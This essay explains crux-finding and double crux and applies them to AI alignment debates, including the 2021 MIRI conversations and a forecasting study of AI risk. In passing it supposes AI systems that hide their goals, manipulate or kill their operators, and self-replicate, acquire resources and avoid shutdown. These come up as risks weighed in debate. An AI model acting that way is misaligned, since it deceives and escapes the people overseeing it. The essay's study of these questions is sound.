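# Naming the cruxes of one's views on AI alignment

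## What is a crux, and how do you find one?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. A view about how dangerous advanced AI will be, or about which research would help, depends on many uncertain claims about how soon very capable systems will arrive, what goals training will give them, and whether people could notice a bad goal in time to correct it. Two researchers can agree on most of these claims and still reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about one, and they may not know which one it is.

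A belief is a *crux* for a conclusion if changing your mind about the belief would change your mind about the conclusion. The EA Forum wiki entry *Crux* gives the example of someone who works on AI safety because they believe transformative AI (AI that reshapes society) will arrive within the next few decades. If they stopped believing that, they would work on another problem.

A *double crux* is a statement that two people disagree about and that is a crux for both. The term also refers to a technique for finding such statements. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, was teaching the technique by 2015. Duncan Sabien, then on its staff, wrote the public explanation, which CFAR published on its site in 2016. The copy on the discussion forum LessWrong, Sabien's *Double crux* (2017), is dated 2 January.

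Sabien's example is a disagreement about school uniforms between two people, here called Ana and Ben. Ana believes A, that middle school students should wear uniforms, and Ben believes they should not. Her reason is B, that uniforms soften class distinctions by making it harder for rich and poor students to judge each other by their clothes. Ben thinks B is wishful thinking. B is a double crux because Ana would give up A if she learned that B was false, and Ben would accept A if he learned that B was true.

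Ana's conditional (if not B, then not A) and Ben's (if B, then A) together make A and B equivalent, but B is more concrete. Researchers could study whether students in uniform judge each other less by wealth, whereas "should" in the original claim leaves much of what Ana and Ben might mean unstated. Sabien counts finding B as success even before anyone settles whether B is true. *Double Crux*, Sabien's later version for CFAR's handbook, defines winning as the point where both people accept the same if-then statements.

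### The published procedure

The technique has four prerequisites. Each person has to be able to think "I might be the one who is wrong" and to assume that the other has reasons for their view. Both also need some confidence that a well-defined question has a true answer, even if nobody could practically find it (for example, how many grasshoppers are alive right now). Finally, they need to be curious about the truth, or at least about how the other person sees things. When only one person knows the technique, CFAR's article recommends approaching the conversation with a simple question, "What do you see that I don't?" A proposal to discuss "underlying reasons" sounds like a trap to someone who is already angry.

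The first of the five steps is to find a disagreement. It can be a difference of degree, as when one person thinks a claim is 60% likely and another thinks it is 90% likely.

Then they operationalize it, which means restating a vague claim so that observation could show it true or false. Sabien advises defining terms, using numbers where possible, choosing a specific test case, and arguing about actions rather than abstract rankings. For example, people can more easily discuss whether Steve should have said hello at the office yesterday than whether he should be more sociable. Similarly, a company can more easily decide how much of its next $10,000 to spend on research than whether research matters more than advertising.

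Some disagreements disappear at this step. Sabien retells a story about Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst in the 1950s, whose team had agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report. Kent discovered that the probabilities they had in mind ranged from 20% to 80%. "Alignment is hard" is probably just as ambiguous. One researcher might mean that the problem needs decades of work and another that the first serious attempt will fail, and they might turn out to agree on both claims.

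The third step is to search for cruxes. Each person can list their own before the two compare lists, so that neither anchors on the other's thinking. They can also search aloud, by saying "I believe X will happen because Y" and naming what would make them stop believing it. When someone can't answer "why do I think this?", Sabien suggests describing the future they expect. For example, describing the better school that uniforms would produce tends to reveal the causal beliefs behind supporting them.

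This is also the step that CFAR had worked out least. Sabien concedes that the search involves "some form of magic" that CFAR's instructors had not pinned down, and that some people soon feel their position has no parts to examine. Others find something like eight partial cruxes, any five of which would be enough. In such cases, Sabien advises saying so and continuing in whatever way seems best. The search still often ends in something that people call a double crux. In one set of CFAR's records, about half of the workshop participants reported finding one, though it is unclear how much weight such reports deserve.

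Next the pair check the link between B and A, a step CFAR calls resonating. They imagine B settled one way and then the other, and watch for any reluctance to draw the matching conclusion about A. Suppose Ana favors dress codes because she thinks they reduce distraction and soften class differences, and she imagines clear evidence that they do neither. If she still wants dress codes, she had other reasons, and she should look for those. People also notice overstatement this way. Sabien describes a person who says that uniforms would cut bullying by half, notices their own doubts, and settles on a weaker claim about overt bullying.

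The fifth step is to repeat the process. B may itself be too vague to settle, so the pair look for a crux of B, then a crux of that, until they reach something they can look up or test. Sabien recommends writing down the current statement so that both people argue about the same words.

Repeating the process can go wrong, as one reader of the handbook chapter described from experience. A group who knew no medicine were arguing about something like whether a surgeon was cutting correctly. They kept looking for testable beliefs among the things they already knew instead of opening a textbook.

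### Looking for cruxes alone

Steps two to five don't require a partner. *Finding Cruxes: Help Reality Punch You in the Face* argues that beginners should start alone, because two people looking for cruxes keep slipping back into ordinary debate, while someone examining their own plans has nobody to justify themselves to. It also suggests practicing on decisions rather than beliefs, since people will notice the consequences of a mistaken plan, but a mistaken opinion about metaphysics may have none.

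A person looking for cruxes alone starts by asking what they would do if they knew their current plan was going to fail. They try to name at least three other options, one of them quite different from the rest. Then they ask questions that might change their choice. Would I still do this if I knew that nobody would use the result? What if it took ten times the resources I vaguely imagine? What would have to go surprisingly well for an alternative to turn out better?

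The answers are more useful when they include specific quantities. For example, someone who expects a project to take a month asks whether they would still do it if it took a year. If not, they consider six months, then three. The crux is roughly the length at which the answer starts to depend on how good the alternative is. The person then checks how long they actually expect the project to take, looks up whatever is easy to find, decides, and watches for early signs that they were wrong.

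The EA Forum's example works the same way. A researcher who says that "AI within a few decades" is a crux can ask whether they would stay in the field if they expected transformative AI in 2040, in 2070 or in 2150. If the decision turns somewhere near 2100, an argument about whether the right date is 2035 or 2045 may be interesting, but it is no crux for the choice of career. (It could still be one for choosing a project within the field.)

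A concrete case can expose a belief in the same way. *Finding Cruxes: Help Reality Punch You in the Face* describes a conversation in which the writer argued to a colleague that empathy makes people more productive. The colleague asked whether the writer was predicting that Elon Musk would get better at his job by becoming more empathetic. The writer might still have considered this more likely than not, but not 90% likely, and until then had never thought of the belief as something that could fail a test.

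### True rejections

A person searching alone can easily name the wrong reason. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of superintelligent AI, described a version of this problem in *Is That Your True Rejection?* (2008). He kept meeting people who said they dismissed his ideas about those risks because he had no PhD, but he doubted that a PhD would have changed their minds. He suspected that they had rejected the ideas at once because the ideas reminded them of science fiction or doomsday cults, and that when someone asked them why, they gave the first respectable justification they found.

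Yudkowsky draws a comparison with Eric Drexler, who proposed molecular nanotechnology and faced the same demand for credentials and technical detail. Drexler spent six years working out the details and earned a PhD for it. As far as Yudkowsky heard, the people who had made the demand did not change their minds.

The missing PhD was an objection but not a crux. The EA Forum entry defines a true rejection as a person's crux for rejecting a view. The two ideas are close but can differ, because Yudkowsky asks what caused the rejection when it happened, while a crux is what would change the person's mind now. Someone may have dismissed AI risk years ago because it sounded like a film plot, and have since found a technical argument that would support the same conclusion on its own. When deciding what to read or investigate next, the question that matters is what would change their mind now. Yudkowsky's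 question is a useful check on the answer, because people can invent cruxes as readily as they invent objections.

The search is also likely to be slow. If two careful people still disagree after a first exchange, Yudkowsky expects the real sources of their disagreement to be hard to communicate or hard to expose, such as specialist knowledge, intuitions that are difficult to put into words, professional habits, or fear of having been wrong. If the true reasons had been easy to share, the argument would already be over. He wants both people to examine their own reasons first, and warns that psychoanalyzing the other person in public tends to wreck the conversation.

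### All or nothing, or a matter of degree

B is a crux for A, in Sabien's strict definition, if A is false whenever B is false. Someone who treats B as a crux in this sense cannot consistently think A more probable than B, because B is true whenever A is. B need not be the only support for A. Dan, another member of CFAR's staff, gives the example of Ron, who wants Britain to raise its top rate of income tax by five percentage points. Ron thinks that inequality is too high, that a small rise would do the economy little harm, and that the government spends extra money usefully. Losing any one of these beliefs would turn him against the proposal, so he has at least three cruxes.

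Many contested views have no such belief underneath them, and Gregory Lewis's objections to double crux start from this point. People at CFAR also use "crux" more loosely. Dan treats being a crux as a matter of degree. If losing a belief would lower someone's confidence in a view from 90% to 60%, that belief is more of a crux than one whose loss would lower it to 85%, and less of a crux than one whose loss would lower it to 10%.

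Logan Riggs, in *Finding Cruxes* (2019), goes further and counts any reason as a crux if losing it would lower confidence at all. If ten coin flips have made someone 99% sure that a coin is fair, each flip is a crux. This makes "crux" a synonym for "consideration", meaning anything that raises or lowers confidence in a conclusion. Dan's graded sense seems the one worth keeping, provided people say how much their confidence would shift.

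How much of a crux something is depends on what else the person already believes. Riggs had tried to give each reason a fixed share of a belief, and a commenter on *Finding Cruxes* showed why this fails, using two coins. One lands heads a third of the time and the other two thirds of the time. Someone picks one at random and throws it three times. With zero, one, two or three heads, the probability that it is the heads-heavy coin is 1/9, 1/3, 2/3 or 8/9. Each additional head multiplies the odds by four, but the first raises the probability by 22 percentage points, the second by 33 and the third by 22.

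### A worked example

The numbers here are invented for illustration. Let A be "AI causes a catastrophe", and let B be some claim that bears on it, say that current training methods tend to produce systems that hide their goals. Ana's credence in A, meaning the probability she gives it, would be 0.30 if she learned that B was true and 0.05 if she learned that it was false. She gives B itself a probability of 0.4. Her present credence in A is then

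0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.15.

Learning that B is true would raise her credence by 0.15, and learning that it is false would lower it by 0.10. Weighting each change by its probability gives the expected shift:

0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.12.

C, by contrast, might be a claim about which company will release the next leading model. Ana gives C a probability of 0.5, and her credence in A would be 0.16 if C is true and 0.14 if it is false. Her credence in A again starts at 0.15, but learning whether C is true would move it by only 0.01. C is a consideration because it bears on A, but if B and C are equally easy to investigate, an hour spent on B should help her far more.

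For any yes-or-no question, the expected shift is 2p(1 − p)d, where p is the probability of B and d is the distance between the two conditional credences. The shift can therefore be small either because the answer hardly matters, as with C, or because the person is already nearly sure of it. If Ana were 99% confident of B, her expected shift would drop to about 0.005, although B would matter to her conclusion just as much as before. Dan makes the same point about Ron, whose views on British tax depend on Britain existing. That is technically a crux, but no one would need to investigate it.

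The expected shift is a simple measure of the *value of information*, which is how much a person expects the answer to a question to change a belief or decision. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues used a measure with that name to study AI risk. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records), and the interviews produced 75 questions whose answers would significantly change the interviewees' views.

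With two people there are two quite different ways to disagree about A, and B helps with only one of them.

| | Probability of B | A, if B | A, if not B | Credence in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **They disagree about B** | | | | |
| Ana | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.075 |
| **They disagree about what B implies** | | | | |
| Ana | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Ben | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.014 |

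In the upper half, Ana and Ben have the same conditional probabilities and disagree only about B. Settling B brings both of them to 0.30 or both to 0.05, which closes the gap of 0.175 between them. This is a double crux in the graded sense, and the technique works for them as Sabien hoped.

In the lower half, Ana and Ben both give B a probability of 0.4, and their credences in A differ by 0.136. That gap would grow to 0.28 if B turned out true and shrink to 0.04 if B turned out false. The expected gap after investigating B is still 0.136, so they cannot expect the investigation to bring them closer. B is a crux for Ana but almost irrelevant to Ben, whose expected shift is about 0.005.

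Ana and Ben would never discover this if they discussed only B. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* suggests taking another person's breakdown of a question and filling in one's own probabilities. If Ben does that with Ana's breakdown, their probabilities match for B but differ for "A, if B", where she has 0.30 and he has 0.02. They need to discuss why Ben thinks a catastrophe is so unlikely even in a world where AI systems hide their goals.

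## How have people used cruxes to form and compare views on alignment?

In a talk at Stanford in January 2020, Buck Shlegeris, then at MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), assigned probabilities to his own reasons for working on AI safety. He published the transcript as *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety* (2020). The argument that had persuaded him as a teenager was that advanced AI would be powerful, so alignment research was needed. It left out, for example, the possibility that AI is 500 years away and that some other technology will transform the world in 20. So he tried to write down every step he needed, including the ones he could not defend well.

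### Five beliefs behind one job

By AGI (artificial general intelligence) Shlegeris meant a system that can do all the kinds of intellectual work that humans do.

| Belief | Confidence, given the beliefs above it | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| AGI would change everything if it arrived in a world like this one | 95% | It costs far too much to run |
| AGI is plausible within 50 years, and nothing as important happens first | 60% | An engineered pandemic, a major war or whole-brain emulation comes first |
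| Technical work done now can make AGI go better | 70% | Developers would fix the problems anyway, or nobody can work on them so early |
| Developers would use a good solution | 70% | The safe system takes years longer to build |
| His own research is the useful kind | 50% | MIRI has chosen the wrong problems |

Multiplying these gave him about 14%, which was somewhat lower than his actual enthusiasm for the work.

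The second belief has the clearest link to his decision. If he learned that AGI was more than 50 years away, he would rethink his life plans, because he doubted his research could improve a single event so far in the future. His evidence about when AGI would arrive was much weaker than his reasoning about why the date mattered. One of his estimates treated each year of AI research as a draw from an urn with an unknown share of winning balls, where a win stands for AGI. After 60 years without a win, the chance of one next year is 1 in 62, and he put the chance over the next 50 years at around 40%. Counting years of work by individual researchers instead of calendar years gave a median wait of ten years or less.

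Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the decision depends on all five beliefs. One commenter on the transcript said that only the first two were cruxes for them. Even if today's technical results turned out to be useless, safety research could train people who will solve the problem later, give the field credibility with AI developers, or show which systems are too risky to build. The commenter could therefore accept all of Shlegeris's probabilities and still have a stronger case for the same job.

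Another commenter asked what the 14% was a chance of. It could be the chance that his work directly saves the world, or the chance that he would choose the same work again with hindsight, and the two probabilities should be very different. A third put the chance of any one person's work having a good effect below 1% but still thought the work worthwhile because the stakes were so large, so the difference between 14% and 1% was not a crux for that person.

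Shlegeris also told the students that when choosing technical projects, he mostly relied on the judgment of Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, rather than his own. He had chosen MIRI over working for Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, partly because his skills suited MIRI better and partly because he thought two people at MIRI were much smarter than he was, while Christiano was only one such person. The reliability of Soares's judgment was probably a crux for the fifth belief, but it is missing from the list.

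### Exercises that train the skill

Shlegeris was analyzing a view he already held, but Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, wrote *Alignment research exercises* (2022) for people still learning to think about the subject. It does not use the word "crux", but several of its exercises train parts of the skill of naming cruxes.

In one exercise, readers describe what it might look like for the circuits hypothesis to be false. The hypothesis is that neural networks build complex concepts out of simpler ones, through connections that researchers can trace and understand. One possible answer is that researchers trace a neat circuit for some behavior and disable it, but the behavior continues. A reader who can't think of any such result probably has only a vague idea of what the hypothesis rules out.

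In another exercise, readers explain why HCH might not be aligned and which assumptions would prevent that. HCH is Christiano's attempt to formalize a person's enlightened judgment, in which the person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies. Readers might list the assumption that people can break hard questions into easy ones, or that small errors don't add up as answers pass between copies. Either assumption could be a crux for anyone whose hopes rest on HCH.

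Ngo also has readers enter their own estimates in Ajeya Cotra's model of AI timelines, much as Ben fills in Ana's breakdown with his own numbers. The model starts from the computation needed to train a neural network as large as a human brain. Readers then say whether the model makes sense and how they would change it. They can also change one input at a time to find out which estimate their forecast depends on.

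In a fourth exercise, readers predict the outcome of an old experiment before looking it up. The experimenters repeatedly selected the smaller groups of insects to see whether the insects would evolve to restrain their breeding. Readers who commit to a guess will find it harder to believe afterwards that they knew the answer all along.

None of these exercises includes the last step, asking what the reader would conclude differently. Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, an eight-week reading course followed by a project, comes closer, though the archived version does not use the word "crux" either. In the first week, Ngo suggests that participants consider which evidence would change their expectations about when AGI will arrive. For the project, they can choose a key belief that would affect their research interests or whether they work on alignment at all, then review the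 literature on it and write up their view. Another option is to make forecasts precise enough to score, and to predict what would significantly change their minds.

The first of these projects amounts to a search for a crux, though it isn't called one. The literature review also helps participants avoid the mistake of the group in the previous section who argued about surgery without opening a textbook. But it was one of many options, so participants could finish the course without choosing it.

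### A double crux that nobody found

In 2018 Ngo and Ben Pace tried the two-person technique in front of an audience in Berkeley. Ngo was optimistic about the value of careers in AI policy and strategy, and Pace was pessimistic. They did not come close to finding a double crux during the event. After much more discussion, Ngo wrote up three cruxes behind Pace's view, and Pace endorsed the wording as broadly accurate.

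- Since the industrial revolution, the impact of small groups has become much more heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme successes account for much of the total.
- People should therefore put serious effort into learning to use high-variance strategies, which usually fail but occasionally succeed enormously.
- AI policy is a poor place to find big wins or to learn that way of thinking.

Ngo disagreed with all three to some degree. He accepted that success had become more heavy-tailed but not that impact had, because someone else would usually have done much the same thing; without Facebook, for example, MySpace would have become the leading social network. On the second claim, he argued that an unusual goal does not require unusual methods, so a startup with a strange idea should probably still raise money and follow the standard advice. On the third, he pointed out that governments had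 driven many of the largest successes of the past half-century, including the eradication of smallpox and the development of the internet. He also expected that AI would cause political and economic shocks at some point, and that governments would then turn to whichever advisers had ideas ready.

One of Ngo's supporting claims, that current information technology had done little for labor productivity, was easy to check. A commenter pointed to economists who credit information technology with much of the American productivity growth of the 1990s and early 2000s. Ngo retracted the claim, adding that it had not been a great way to make his overall point anyway. The question he and Pace had found could be answered, but it was not a crux for Ngo.

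At the end of the write-up, Ngo listed deeper differences between his views and Pace's. Ngo thought researchers would probably find a technical solution to alignment, but he gave only about even odds of the careful oversight that most solutions would need. Pace thought a technical solution was unlikely, but expected people to implement one well if it existed. Ngo also gave more weight to long timelines and slow takeoffs (a gradual rise in AI's abilities and effects). He wanted a broad, diverse community working on existential risk, while Pace wanted a smaller and more committed one.

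The first difference seems to explain the argument about policy careers better than any of the three claims. Suppose that a good outcome requires both a solution and its proper use, and that policy work can halve the chance of misuse. If Ngo puts the probability of a solution at 0.7 and of its proper use at 0.5, policy work adds 0.7 × 0.25, or about 0.18, to the chance of a good outcome. If Pace puts them at 0.2 and 0.9, it adds 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.01. Of these probabilities, only the 0.5 comes from Ngo's write-up. With estimates this far apart, they could have disagreed about policy even if they had agreed completely about heavy tails.

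### The MIRI conversations of 2021

MIRI organized a much longer exchange in the autumn of 2021. Its researchers argued by text chat with people from other groups who worked on alignment, forecasting and strategy, including Christiano, Cotra, Ngo and Rohin Shah. Rob Bensinger edited the logs, which MIRI (2021) describes as deliberately raw, and posted them as *2021 MIRI Conversations*.

Ngo and Yudkowsky went first, on 5 and 8 September, with Soares moderating. Between sessions, Ngo wrote summaries of both positions, and Yudkowsky corrected the wording.

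Yudkowsky's case for pessimism began with the claim that the builders of the first AGI would need to use it for a "pivotal act" that prevents others from building an AGI that destroys the world. Even in a good scenario, he expected the builders to have between three months and two years before too many others could build one. He thought any AI capable of a pivotal act would be extremely hard to align.

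Ngo suggested his own pivotal act, having the AI do alignment research faster than humans can. Yudkowsky replied that this would be even more dangerous than having it design nanotechnology, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in detail. Ngo answered, "Okay, this seems like a crux on my end," and asked whether it was a crux for Yudkowsky that an AI could understand the world much better than humans while being much less agentic, meaning less inclined to pursue goals of its own. Yudkowsky did not answer yes or no, but said he would have learned something very new about intelligence if certain hard problems turned out not to require a search for high-scoring outcomes.

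Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed more about one test case than their positions would suggest. Yudkowsky thought it plausible that someone could build an AI that proved theorems far better than humans without wanting anything in the real world. Ngo took this as evidence that ability and agency can be separated. Yudkowsky thought it hardly mattered, since he knew of no way to save the world with theorems alone. He said that if there were one, it would immediately become the obvious line of research. His crux was whether any relatively safe ability is powerful enough to be worth having, so Ngo's examples of safe abilities would not persuade him without a plan for using them.

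Much of the second session was about consequentialism, which in Yudkowsky's sense means choosing actions by searching for those that lead to a desired outcome. Ngo suggested that a system that only writes plans for hypothetical situations might be safer than one that acts on its own goals. Yudkowsky granted that it might be slightly safer, but said someone could make it dangerous without changing anything inside it, by giving it the real world as its hypothetical situation. In his view, the danger came from the difficulty of the work and the power of the search, whoever carried out the plan.

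Ngo then asked whether training could produce an AI that spent 99% of its effort on the task and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out its plan. Yudkowsky answered that if an AI designing nanotechnology spent 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators, it would be lethal. But he named something that might change his mind. If designing nanotechnology took the same kind of thinking as predicting how proteins fold, which the AI system AlphaFold 2 already did, a successor to AlphaFold might design it safely. Neither pursued this, although it is one of the more testable suggestions in the log.

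Yudkowsky also objected to Ngo's summaries. He asked readers not to call anything his "main" idea or "key" point, and he changed Ngo's description of consequentialism from "the core concept" to "a concept". He said he had talked about it at length because people kept getting stuck on it, and that he would have talked about something else with different opponents. This makes it harder to identify participants' cruxes from a debate, because the topic that takes up the most time may be a crux for the person who doubts it but an obvious background fact for the person who defends it.

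### What counts as evidence for an abstract theory?

At the end of the second session, Ngo said he thought Yudkowsky was trusting one big abstraction, consequentialism, too much. He thought Yudkowsky had done the same with recursive self-improvement in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. In recursive self-improvement, an AI improves its own design and becomes better at improving it further, but AI had advanced a great deal since the debate without this. Soares picked Ngo's comparison as the starting point for the next session.

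When Ngo and Yudkowsky resumed their discussion on 14 September, Yudkowsky said that his old argument was still correct about what a sufficiently capable AI could do to itself, but that he had overlooked a more boring route to powerful AI, which happened first. Ngo replied that the old argument had assumed, without saying so, that nothing else would make its abstraction much less relevant. Yudkowsky accepted that, and said his present argument already allowed for surprises because he kept saying that people should prepare for a "miracle". Ngo had taken the word to mean an event of negligible probability, but Yudkowsky would say only that the chance of a miracle saving us was below 10%. After this, Ngo was "significantly less confident" about how much they disagreed on AI cognition.

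The next disagreement was harder to resolve. Yudkowsky saw consequentialism as part of expected utility theory, in which an agent weighs outcomes by their value to it and their likelihood. Ngo asked which successful predictions people had made with the theory. Yudkowsky's examples were that people want some things more than others, and that they will look for ways around a regulation that stops them from making money. Ngo objected that everyone already knew this. He argued that people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits data they have already seen, and that advance predictions are roughly the only reliable protection. He expected that a theory deep enough to help us understand future AI would have led to some unexpected insight by now.

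Yudkowsky thought that this standard would throw away good evidence. Evolutionary psychology predicts that people enjoy sex, and many conceivable theories of the mind do not, even though a skeptic could dismiss the prediction as common sense. General intelligence had only two major data points, natural selection and humans, and he thought anyone who refused to reason from them would end up using some other theory without admitting it. He said he already allowed for the lack of advance predictions by being less confident than he would be about thermodynamics. Later, when Ngo asked for his biggest disagreement with Christiano's essay on takeoff speeds, Yudkowsky asked whether Ngo had demanded the same kind of evidence from the essay.

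Ngo has the stronger argument on whether extreme confidence is justified. Yudkowsky's examples support the claim that capable agents weigh outcomes, but they would look much the same whether or not training could keep an AI's goals narrow, which was the point in dispute. Yudkowsky's question about the essay was still fair, because anyone who demands advance predictions has to demand them of optimistic theories too.

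Soares called this a possible "meta-crux" about which observations justify which conclusions. It resembles the case where Ana and Ben agree on the probability of B but not on what B implies. Both men knew what had happened in AI since 2008, and more facts of the same kind would not have settled their disagreement. They moved on without resolving it.

### Where they thought the disagreement lay

Ngo then tried to find out which impressive things Yudkowsky thought AI could do before the world ended. Yudkowsky thought that before then AI could not make two strawberries that were identical down to their cells, and he did not expect it to visibly raise economic growth. He would not have been surprised by online companions that talked much like humans.

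In his written summary of the first session, Ngo described the disagreement as one about the order in which AI would gain abilities. He expected AI to far surpass humans at understanding the world, and at narrower work such as alignment research, before it far surpassed them at seeking power. Yudkowsky expected the gap between the two to be smaller than almost anyone thinks. Soares compared plans that can change the course of history to lasers, because every part must work in the same direction. He suspected the crux was how much people could achieve with AI that only combines large numbers of shallow patterns, before anyone builds the laser-like kind.

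By the end of the third session, these had merged into the question of whether there would be a long period in which AI was useful enough to help solve the problem but not yet capable of taking over. Ngo wrote that the crux had hinged "to a surprising extent" on takeoff speeds. He now had a reasonable outline of Yudkowsky's views, had not changed his mind much, and was unsure what would resolve the remaining disagreement. Shah, commenting a week later, took one of Yudkowsky's points about regulation as some evidence that there would be less AI in everyday use before dangerous AI arrived, but he was not sure how much it should change his estimate of the overall risk.

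### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed takeoff speeds directly in the logs that followed. Christiano expected AI's impact to grow gradually and fairly predictably as developers added computing power, whereas Yudkowsky expected a sudden and unpredictable jump. They also looked for nearer events they disagreed about, and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school students. Christiano recorded the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest could win a gold medal in any year up to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%.

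In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced systems that had reached the gold medal standard by solving five of the six problems. If we take Christiano's probability as exactly 8% and Yudkowsky's as exactly 16%, this result was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view, so an observer who had trusted them equally should now favor Yudkowsky by two to one. If every AI had failed, the same observer should have favored Christiano by only 0.92 to 0.84, or about 1.1 to one.

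This is more than the earlier conversations produced, since both men had given numbers and the result favored one of them. But it is weak evidence about takeoff. A gold medal in 2025 could come from steady progress that was faster than Christiano expected, and Yudkowsky's view implied only that such surprises are common, not that this one would happen. The result also doesn't show how long AI will remain useful before it becomes dangerous, the question Ngo had ended on.

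## Does looking for cruxes work?

Two people who look for a crux might find one, disagree less, or form more accurate beliefs. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, they might find a double crux that nobody knows how to investigate, or come to agree on something false. CFAR recorded how often participants thought they had found a double crux. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting and how to improve it, measured whether searching for cruxes narrowed a disagreement about AI. Neither organization has shown that the search makes beliefs more accurate.

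### CFAR's workshop records

During the double crux class, workshop participants paired off, chose something they disagreed about and tried the technique for about 20 minutes, with a few staff members on hand to help. Each then filled in a short form. Of 124 people, 61 (49%) said they had found a double crux. Those 61 rated the value of the conversation at 8.08 out of 10 on average, while the other 63 rated it at 7.56.

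The ratings varied more with the choice of topic. People who had easily found an interesting disagreement gave an average of 8.14, and the rest gave 7.08. CFAR's published averages are detailed enough to separate the two effects:

| Average rating of the conversation | Found a double crux | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Easily found a disagreement | 8.4 (43 people) | 7.9 (43 people) |
| Had more difficulty | 7.4 (18 people) | 6.8 (20 people) |

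Conversations that found a double crux were rated about half a point higher in both rows, so the choice of topic doesn't explain the difference. But people who enjoyed a conversation may have been more willing to say it had produced a double crux, and nobody else checked whether it had. The form had no question about whether anyone had changed their mind.

Sabien had named some cruxes about the technique. Sabien would value it highly if people could find double cruxes in 40 to 70% of disagreements, value it somewhat less at 25 to 40%, and lean toward giving up on it at 10 to 25%. The 49% falls in the top range, but it comes from disagreements that participants picked for the exercise, with instructors nearby.

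Gregory Lewis, a critic of double crux who had worked in public health, proposed an easy way to check reported cruxes. If "crux" is used strictly, it is inconsistent to be more confident of a belief than of its crux. Lewis suggested asking people for both probabilities, and offered to bet that more than a quarter of reported cruxes would break this rule. A high failure rate would mean that people were calling strong considerations cruxes.

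CFAR also made one informal comparison, at a workshop. Two instructors taught double crux to half of the participants, while Sabien talked with the other half about how conversations go wrong and what a good one needs. By Sabien's account, the double crux group did noticeably better at resolving disagreements afterward. However, only that group had learned to turn a disagreement into specific predictions or observations. That skill may account for the whole difference, and people can use it without looking for cruxes. The two halves also had different teachers.

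### Can participants judge whether it helped?

Lewis thought such evidence should hardly persuade anyone, including CFAR. The staff had invented the technique, and CFAR's income and reputation depended on good results. Many participants had paid a lot to attend and might not want to admit they had wasted their money. They had also spent several days with people they liked, which could make every class seem more useful. Lewis compared CFAR to a chiropractor who sincerely reports that the treatment works. He wanted outcomes that participants' positive feelings could not influence, such as an independent assessor's ratings of their conversations.

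Sabien accepted that self-deception and pressure to conform were reasonable hypotheses, but said critics were ignoring a lot of experience. CFAR had taught the technique to several hundred people at workshops and had kept it while dropping other classes, whereas many of the doubters had only read about it. Sabien offered to try it in public with any skeptic. Lewis declined because hundreds of people's impressions had already failed to convince him, and one more would add little.

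Another CFAR instructor, Eli Tyre, defended double crux more narrowly. Tyre had seen it resolve disagreements completely, though mostly between CFAR staff. In one case, two people arguing about open borders found they disagreed about how many more people would immigrate, and settled that with published statistics and a rough estimate. But Tyre thought most of the benefit came from using parts of the technique in ordinary conversation, such as asking yourself what would change your mind.

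Lewis is right about the records. They show that people liked the exercise and often thought it had worked, which is a reason to run a proper trial but doesn't replace one. Tyre's claim is more plausible than the claim that the full procedure works, but CFAR's forms did not test it either.

### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

The Forecasting Research Institute's study used numerical forecasts, so it could measure whether people's forecasts moved closer together. It followed a 2022 tournament in which the median AI expert gave a 3% probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers suspected the participants had not engaged with each other enough, or the superforecasters had not absorbed the arguments.

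In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested these suspicions with an adversarial collaboration, a joint study by people who disagree, designed to find the source of their disagreement. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, many recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts.

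The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Participants debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other group. On these calls, each person summarized the other's view and the two then looked for cruxes, usually with a moderator. A crux in this study was a question, normally one with an answer by 2030, whose answer would, on average, most change forecasts of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Participants and organizers came up with about 250 candidates and made forecasts on the most promising.

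| Median forecast of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even this small convergence had little to do with the discussions. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them gave the policy response to AI as their reason, since governments and the public were starting to take the risk more seriously after GPT-4 came out. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one changed a forecast only to correct a typing error.

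The study had no comparison group that spent the same hours talking without looking for cruxes, so it can't show whether the search was better or worse than ordinary discussion. It does show that careful people can search for two months, with professional help, and still give probabilities that differ by a factor of more than 150.

### The best crux they found

The question that did most to bring the groups' views together was whether METR, or a similar organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median skeptic 1%. It was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a skeptic with a concerned participant.

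Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with the middle pair in their ranking, whom they call Blake and Yael.

| | Chance that METR finds these abilities | Catastrophe, if it does | Catastrophe, if it does not | Current forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (skeptic) | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% | 0.20% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% | 22.9% |

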